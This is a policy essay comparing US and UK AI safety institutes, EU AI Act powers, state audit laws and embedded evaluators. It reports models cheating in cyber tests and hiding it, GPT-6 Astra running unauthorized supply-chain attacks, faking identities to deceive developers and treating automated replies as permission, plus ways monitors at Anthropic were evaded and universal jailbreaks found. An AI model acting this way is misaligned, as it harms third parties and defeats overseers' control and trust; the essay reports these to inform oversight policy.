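Published comparisons of the two budgets imply that AISI's is roughly $80 million to $90 million. They give different ratios because only one counts a loan to CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times that amount, or roughly $90 million.

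AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the gap between their budgets is even larger. This may be partly because AISI also supports research elsewhere. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which has several outside partners and £27 million in total funding, announced grants to 60 projects. The difference in testing capacity is therefore probably smaller than the difference in budgets.

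CAISI's budget hasn't grown in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

No law specifically establishes either institute. Congress has never formally authorized CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In Britain, a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

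| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Legal basis | Created by the executive branch, without authorization from Congress | A government body without statutory powers |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers, most of them foreign |
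| Published model assessments since September 2025 | Five known, all of Chinese models, the latest in July 2026 | American and Chinese models, the latest in December 2026 |

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall led CAISI next, but he resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

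In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website describing CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements still seem to be in effect, since two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing models as before.

According to Transformer, the administration ordered CAISI in June to stop publishing model assessments. CAISI still published two assessments of Chinese models in July, so the order may have covered only American models or allowed exceptions for foreign ones. The Associated Press mentions August, which is when Congress started asking about the halt. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

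Even before the halt, CAISI had told the public little about American models. UK AISI lists two pre-release assessments of American models with its American counterpart, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 that December. The next joint assessment on the list is of Kimi K3, more than a year and a half later.

In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

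The new arrangement could make CAISI more influential than it was in June's dispute over Fable 5. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection might also bring more money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Regular publication would let outsiders notice if that happened, so informal reporting is more troubling when CAISI publishes nothing.

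### What the testers found in developers' safeguards

AISI's record on safeguards is the best evidence that officials can find flaws developers have missed. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, as does Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AISI was probably the first to find most of these, because developers test their own safeguards before inviting outsiders to do so and have good reason to fix any flaws they find.

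*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from DSIT, the ministry responsible for AISI, reports that AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its testers needed about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak for one model than for a model of the previous generation, several hours instead of minutes. Two months after the release, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search in the same way, the need for extra hours of expert work may protect a model less than the 40-fold figure suggests.

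CAISI has also found serious flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits it with discovering two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked the released version, so users were already exposed. The public knows about this finding because OpenAI chose to describe it, and CAISI may have found other flaws that neither it nor a developer has disclosed.

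### What AISI found about the models' behaviour

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, AISI reported that every model it had examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models' answers often didn't acknowledge the cheating. A developer could have found this problem in its own models, but AISI could show that it was common to several firms.

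AISI's September tests of GPT-6 Astra led to a sharper disagreement with its developer, OpenAI. The tests covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on. AISI ran the tests in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

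The model still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local systems. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI had published a much more reassuring account on 3 September. The opening summary of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding tasks offer few reasons to attack anybody, whereas AISI's exercise was about hacking. But the improvement OpenAI measured evidently didn't extend to every setting.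 On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

Astra may have behaved differently in AISI's test because it noticed signs of a simulation, which weakens the result. A model might attack a target it believes to be fake but leave a real one alone. Based on its review of the transcripts and on earlier incidents, however, AISI thinks it is possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

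Those incidents included AISI's own accident in July, in which an agent used similar tactics on a real open-source project. AISI says information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing models, though it can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. This is a reason to give official testers details of developers' incidents, including near misses.

### A test that lasted one attempt

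In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens.

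GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error made the exercise easier than AISI had intended. The models began with access to internal systems, though without login credentials, so the results don't show that they could have broken in from outside. The error applied to all three models, so it doesn't explain why the two Astra models did so much better than Sol.

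OpenAI's September system card had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. AISI's result therefore confirmed a developer's claim, as its Mythos Preview results had in April, and became public three months after the model's release.

AISI had consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when building its harder networks, and the centre turned the result into advice for businesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the centre's recommendations, which include fixing vulnerabilities within hours and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. The centre acknowledged that the advice was not new, only more urgent, and that the test didn't show whether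 a model could evade a competent security team.

The prime minister also received the results before the public did. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that he had them before a speech in which he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. AISI's staff are unusually close to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI's interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency.

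Zero Energy also shows why a public evaluator needs a steady budget. AISI had expected to use it for much longer, but one new model made it nearly useless for measuring further progress. An institute with CAISI's budget would find it hard to spend five months on each replacement.

### AISI's dependence on American firms and officials

AISI can do this work only while foreign companies allow it. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Commons' upper counterpart, the House of Lords, that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of testing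 before a release.

AISI couldn't test Mythos 5.1 as a customer because the model wasn't on public sale. In a letter that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the American government had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report. Anthropic declined to comment on that report, but had said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

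Their suspicion looked more reasonable later in September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that AISI would also miss out on new models from both companies. According to the Indian Express's account of those reports, the White House had asked the companies to withhold the models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The June export controls had given both companies good reason to take such a request seriously.

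In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name them all, so it's unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. When asked how secure the access was, he said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome would be.

AISI has the staff, but the companies it most needs to test are under US jurisdiction, so more money wouldn't solve this problem for Britain. The US government gives its own institute, CAISI, a fraction of AISI's budget. An American review before British testing might make sense for a model with military uses, but if CAISI can't do the review quickly, the delay leaves both governments knowing less about the model.

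AISI can partly compensate by being useful to others. Since December 2025 it has coordinated an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, which has ten countries and includes the United States and the European Union, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Shared methods could help smaller countries test models already on sale, but wouldn't give them access to unreleased ones.

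### DualChem: sharing the work with a contractor

A small institute can stretch its budget by having a contractor do some of the work, as CAISI did with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for public and private customers. They announced a research agreement in February 2025 and produced their first benchmark, DualChem, in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed experience in building tests. Under Thurnherr and colleagues' scheme, DualChem is a test written jointly by an institute and a contractor.

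DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either good or harmful purposes, such as how to synthesise a particular molecule. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a model can refuse without much judgement. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67% correctly.

More worryingly, Scale found that the models were no more likely to refuse questions that carried a high risk and little benefit. They often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use.

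Scale's research lead described the aim as measuring how much a novice gains from a model. The accuracy scores don't measure this directly, because a novice may fail to use a correct answer or may already be able to find it in a textbook. The government would need a human uplift study to know how much the model helped.

The division of labour seems sensible, since Scale supplied capacity that CAISI lacked and officials kept control of the subject. Scale kept the questions private, but CAISI should still check who can see them, because Scale also has private customers. Scale also published the results when CAISI was publishing little or nothing itself. A contractor can therefore keep some government-backed research public, but only what it is free to release.

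### Is an evaluator without powers worth having?

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has criticised much of the proposed AI regulation, defended CAISI in early 2025, when federal job cuts threatened nearly all of its staff. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, he argued that assessing whether AI could help people cause catastrophes is obviously a job for government. The institute already had talented staff and agreements with developers, which would be hard to rebuild if it closed. He wanted it to have more funding.

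Ball saw the institute's lack of regulatory power as an advantage because it removed most of his worries about officials misusing the institute. He also wanted it to help produce tests for everyday uses of AI. Under current rules, a hospital considering an AI system for its records has to act responsibly and write a report about it. With good tests, the hospital could find out whether the system works, and its regulator could write a specific rule. A reader replied that existing regulators should pay for such tests in most industries and that the institute should keep a narrower focus, which is probably right given CAISI's present budget.

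Developers like this arrangement too, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. When CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, taxpayers paid for skilled security work that improved a commercial product. Companies can also cite official testers to reassure customers, as Anthropic did when it reported CAISI's praise for its safeguards. They take on very few obligations in return, because nobody in government or industry is legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

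Serena Oduro of the research organisation Data & Society objected to CAISI's position as industry's main contact in government. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), she pointed out that CAISI's mission now included guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. An institute with that mission may be reluctant to publish something that a foreign regulator could use against an American firm.

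Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest developers are also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside evaluators. AISI has shown part of that role by comparing rival firms' models, finding weaknesses that developers then acknowledged, and publishing a result about Astra that was awkward for OpenAI. The public can't tell whether CAISI has done as much in private.

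The criticism that AISI lacks power is harder to answer. AISI's report on Astra came out 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, and AISI could not have delayed the release. Its influence depends on developers and ministers choosing to listen. It is also not very accountable to Parliament. In a September letter, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

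Ball's concern about misuse still matters. A technical institute that can block products will attract more lobbying from companies and more interference from politicians, and CAISI has already had plenty of interference without that power. A government could keep the testers advisory and give another body the authority to act on their findings, as long as that body had to explain publicly when it ignored them.

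### Proposals to strengthen CAISI

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make CAISI permanent by law. He argues that its work should continue from one administration to the next, and that its model evaluations would help the regulators of individual industries. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Kratsios supported him in January 2026 but wanted CAISI to focus on standards. In July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI needed resources to test models.

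In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, slightly more than AISI's current budget. The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit models. CAISI would then act more like a regulator, but if it kept running its own tests, it would face the conflict that Kalkar and colleagues warn about.

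Obernolte's narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has made more progress. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would give CAISI a legal basis and $20 million a year, only about a third more than CAISI has this year including the loan. Obernolte had proposed $100 million in an amendment but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources said instead that he withdrew it because a procedural rule capped the figure at $20 million.

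The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has experience with national security and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. A move to the Defense Department would bring expertise in military uses, but probably more secrecy.

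The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hopes to combine it with related bills for a possible vote in December.

Legal recognition would make it harder for a future administration to close CAISI and might help it attract staff. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the troubles of 2026, because an institute with a legal basis can still lose its director after four days or be ordered to stop publishing. To prevent that, the law would also have to limit when the White House may remove the director and require CAISI to release its findings, except for dangerous details.

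## Compulsory access and outside audits: the European Union and the American states

CAISI and AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Legislators can instead give officials the right to examine a model, or require the developer to hire an outside examiner. The European Union has given officials that right and has partly adopted the second approach through a code of practice. Illinois has passed legislation requiring outside audits, while California and New York mainly require developers to disclose what they do.

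### What developers must test under EU law

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models on the European market. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

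The Act doesn't define what counts as a good test. Most of that detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply. A developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission by other means. Most of the relevant companies have signed, and Meta is the best-known exception.

Signatories to the Code have to consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful people; and loss of human control over the model. Their tests should be reproducible and indicate how the model would behave outside the test. The Code defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of what a model can do. A developer that gave its model a tiny token budget in a cyber test would have trouble defending the result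 under that definition.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception avoids wasting evaluators' time on trivial updates, but the developer makes the initial judgement that the new model is similar. The second is realistic, because evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help end the shortage.

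The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. But the Act was written mainly with products in mind, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act might not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to sell it. The Commission could reply that Article 55 also mentions risks from a model's development.

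### What the Commission can now demand

For a year after the duties began, the European Commission could discuss problems with developers but couldn't fine them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them to hand over documents, give it access to a model and reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or order its withdrawal or recall. The Commission says it still prefers to start with technical discussions and may use these powers when those aren't enough.

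The AI Office therefore evaluates models only in certain circumstances, not routinely before release. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Office must first consult a board of national representatives. It may then evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The second ground is fairly broad, so the Office could act before an accident happens.

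The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything available to the developer's own employees. This goes beyond white-box access, which outside evaluators rarely get. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers did. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions from those logs and train its next model on the answers.

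According to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a developer that refuses access or gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1% for refusals, but Article 101 doesn't contain one. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A fine that large makes refusal a serious commercial decision, unlike turning down AISI.

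In an emergency that threatens serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it finishes investigating, if it has preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law. This power is clearer than the one the US Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, because the rules specify what the Commission has to show. They don't specify how capable a model must be to count as an emergency.

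These powers depend on a developer wanting European customers. If Anthropic offers a model only to American partners, as it reportedly did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission has a weak basis for demanding access. Mythos Preview raised a milder form of the same problem, because Anthropic chose which organisations could use it. Anthropic did offer the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but this was voluntary, like the arrangements AISI already relies on.

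### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers within a month of gaining them. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

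The Commission hadn't named the recipients. It confirmed recent contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but wouldn't tell reporters whether either had received a request, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article on the Ukrainian site Kurs. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the requests concerned the summer's incidents or were a general check on the industry.

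Sending requests to every signatory of the Code would also be useful. Christoph suggested this before the powers took effect, as a way to establish a routine and find gaps before they became normal practice. But a request for documents mostly gives officials information the company already has, so it can't uncover a problem the company has missed.

### How much the AI Office can test for itself

The Commission has very few testing staff relative to its legal powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before the powers took effect, reported that 40 people worked on AI safety. Besides testing, they have to read reports, hold the technical discussions and prepare enforcement cases. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

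The Office contracts out much of its technical work, though the Commission keeps the legal authority. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of them on particular risks. A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will spend three years working out how someone might misuse a model, building tests for those situations and assessing frontier models. It will also brief the Commission on new models and elicitation techniques.

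These are small sums for frontier testing. If all six lots lasted three years, the whole tender would come to about €3 million a year, a few per cent of AISI's budget. Split equally, that would give each lot about €500,000 a year, while METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing credits to study a single incident at OpenAI. The Commission can demand that a developer provide a fast enough connection to its model, which should save some money, but it still needs people who know how to get the model to perform at its best.

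One member of the winning group, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract to build biological tests for CAISI. The overlap could help the two governments compare results. But if SecureBio overlooks a type of biological threat, both governments' official tests could miss it.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to hire any.

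SB 53 also covers models that companies use only internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In this respect, California's law is broader than the AI Act's definition, but the state gets only the developer's summary.

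Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack would probably count only under another category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That category excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an escape, so it is arguable whether the exclusion applies.

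New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires similar companies to publish safety frameworks, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. California can also seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company just reaching the revenue threshold, the EU's 3% would be about $15 million, and the difference grows with revenue.

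Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest towards outside examination. It requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit ..." (quoted in Charnock et al.). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that requires a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its defences against them.

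Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could then have used the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 and given the public a way to report misconduct by them, but it would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

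### An audit can pass a weak test

An audit of the Illinois kind checks whether a developer followed its own framework, whereas a capability assessment measures what a model can do. Suppose a developer commits to running ten attempts at a simulated network attack before each release, with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, and to adding safeguards if any attempt succeeds. All ten fail, and the company releases the model. The auditor can correctly report that the company kept its commitment. But the model might have succeeded with a larger token budget, as AISI's experiments with such budgets showed, so the company may have released a model that could carry out the attack.

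A capability test has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show how a developer's staff behave. AISI could have measured GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities perfectly in June without learning that OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet and had let the evaluation continue. An auditor could have found this out by reading the security alerts and asking who made each decision.

Legislators could get some of both by requiring auditors to judge whether the company's framework is good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company with industry best practice as well as its own policies, and to choose their own measures instead of just validating the company's. That would make the auditor's job much harder, because an accountant can check whether a company followed a written procedure, but only someone with experience of elicitation would know that 10 million tokens was too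 few.

Letting companies write their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little and to word it vaguely, because each specific promise gives an auditor another chance to find a violation. The EU's Code reduces this problem by setting some minimum standards for tests. A state law could do the same by referring to a published standard, though someone would have to update the standard as models improved.

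### Evaluators who work inside the company

The examiner needs to see how the company works, whether the law calls for an official evaluation or a private audit. In a paper published in September 2026, Charnock and colleagues argue for "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work.

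The main advantage is that evaluators can see what happens around the model. An outsider who receives a copy can test the model's abilities, but may not know which company systems it can reach, who reads the alerts or how often staff make exceptions. Evaluators can also follow up an odd finding more easily, by walking over to the engineer responsible. The authors also think sensitive material is safer, because evaluators can use the developer's own computers and the developer doesn't have to send credentials over the internet.

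The arrangement has precedents in nuclear power and banking. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have permanent offices at nuclear plants. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. American bank examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems and a scope set in advance.

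All of these inspectors work for public authorities, and the companies can't dismiss them. So far, AI developers are inspected by private parties who need the company's permission. Charnock and colleagues mention contract clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication as one way to manage its legal and reputational risk. Such a clause would defeat much of the purpose, because the findings most worth publishing are those a company would most want to stop. What they recommend is stronger, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and only a narrow right for the developer to remove sensitive information. Serious problems that the company didn't fix would go to its board and, as the practice matured, to a government body.

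The authors also make what seems to me the best argument for compulsion, although they offer it as a drawback of voluntary schemes.

If a developer gives evaluators access and they find something embarrassing, it may face bad publicity and lawsuits that a rival could avoid by refusing access. A law requiring every large developer to give access would remove that disadvantage.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

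When the paper came out, evaluators had completed two embedded assessments. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. The second was the six-day investigation by METR and Redwood at OpenAI.

The Anthropic exercise found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different program, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A bug also made the monitors miss agents started by other agents, and METR found simple ways to persuade the monitors not to raise an alarm. METR's account doesn't mention testing what Anthropic's staff did after an alarm, the stage at which OpenAI's response failed in June.

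This is good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find problems a capable developer has missed, but because one person examined part of one company, it is weak evidence of how many they would find in general.

In September Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to having embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Six companies also accepted outside auditors that month in a voluntary White House accord. Charnock and colleagues describe the chief executives' statements as commitments and don't report a permanent team at either company. Neither promise specifies who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish or whether the company can end the arrangement.

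### Who chooses the examiner, and who pays

The arrangements differ in how far they keep the examiner from depending on the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU official evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | Only at the risk of a large fine |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Usually the developer, if anyone | Only under the exceptions, once it has signed |
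| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | No |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The developer, by invitation | No fee, but OpenAI gave METR computing credits | Yes |
| US examination of national banks | The regulator | Banks, through fees to the regulator | No |

The EU's Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. This clearly excludes a subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it excludes a small non-profit that gets a third of its income from one developer, or one that charges nothing but needs the developer's goodwill to be invited back.

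The Commission has more specific rules for experts it appoints itself. It must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't ban such ties, which is probably sensible while so few people can evaluate models, but a strict reading could rule out many of the best candidates. For example, Charnock and colleagues list SecureBio among the organisations that have tested developers' models, and the Commission would have to weigh any contract behind that work before appointing SecureBio to evaluate a model.

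The prospect of a future job can compromise an examiner as much as present fees. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want similar waiting periods before an AI auditor can work for a developer they audited, and before a developer's former employee can audit it. The field is small, so each such rule makes it harder to find auditors.

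The banking arrangement resembles the common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI, since the industry pays and no bank can choose its examiner. A similar arrangement for AI would remove the most obvious conflict of interest in the Illinois model, although the auditor would still rely on the developer for most of its information.

### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

The best-known failure of delegated safety checks involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

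The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under an arrangement introduced in 2005, the manufacturer chose these employees and its managers supervised them. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 people in the programme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a House committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

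Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, which changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres, and added software called MCAS to compensate. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed conditions and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The revised version could also activate on a single sensor's reading.

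The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing didn't send the FAA's certification engineers documents explaining this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had presented the software as a modification of an existing system, so it attracted less attention than a new one would have.

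Boeing also had a warning that the FAA never received. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House committee, at least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and didn't report it.

Better information did not lead the FAA to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash. An FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

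### What Congress changed in 2020

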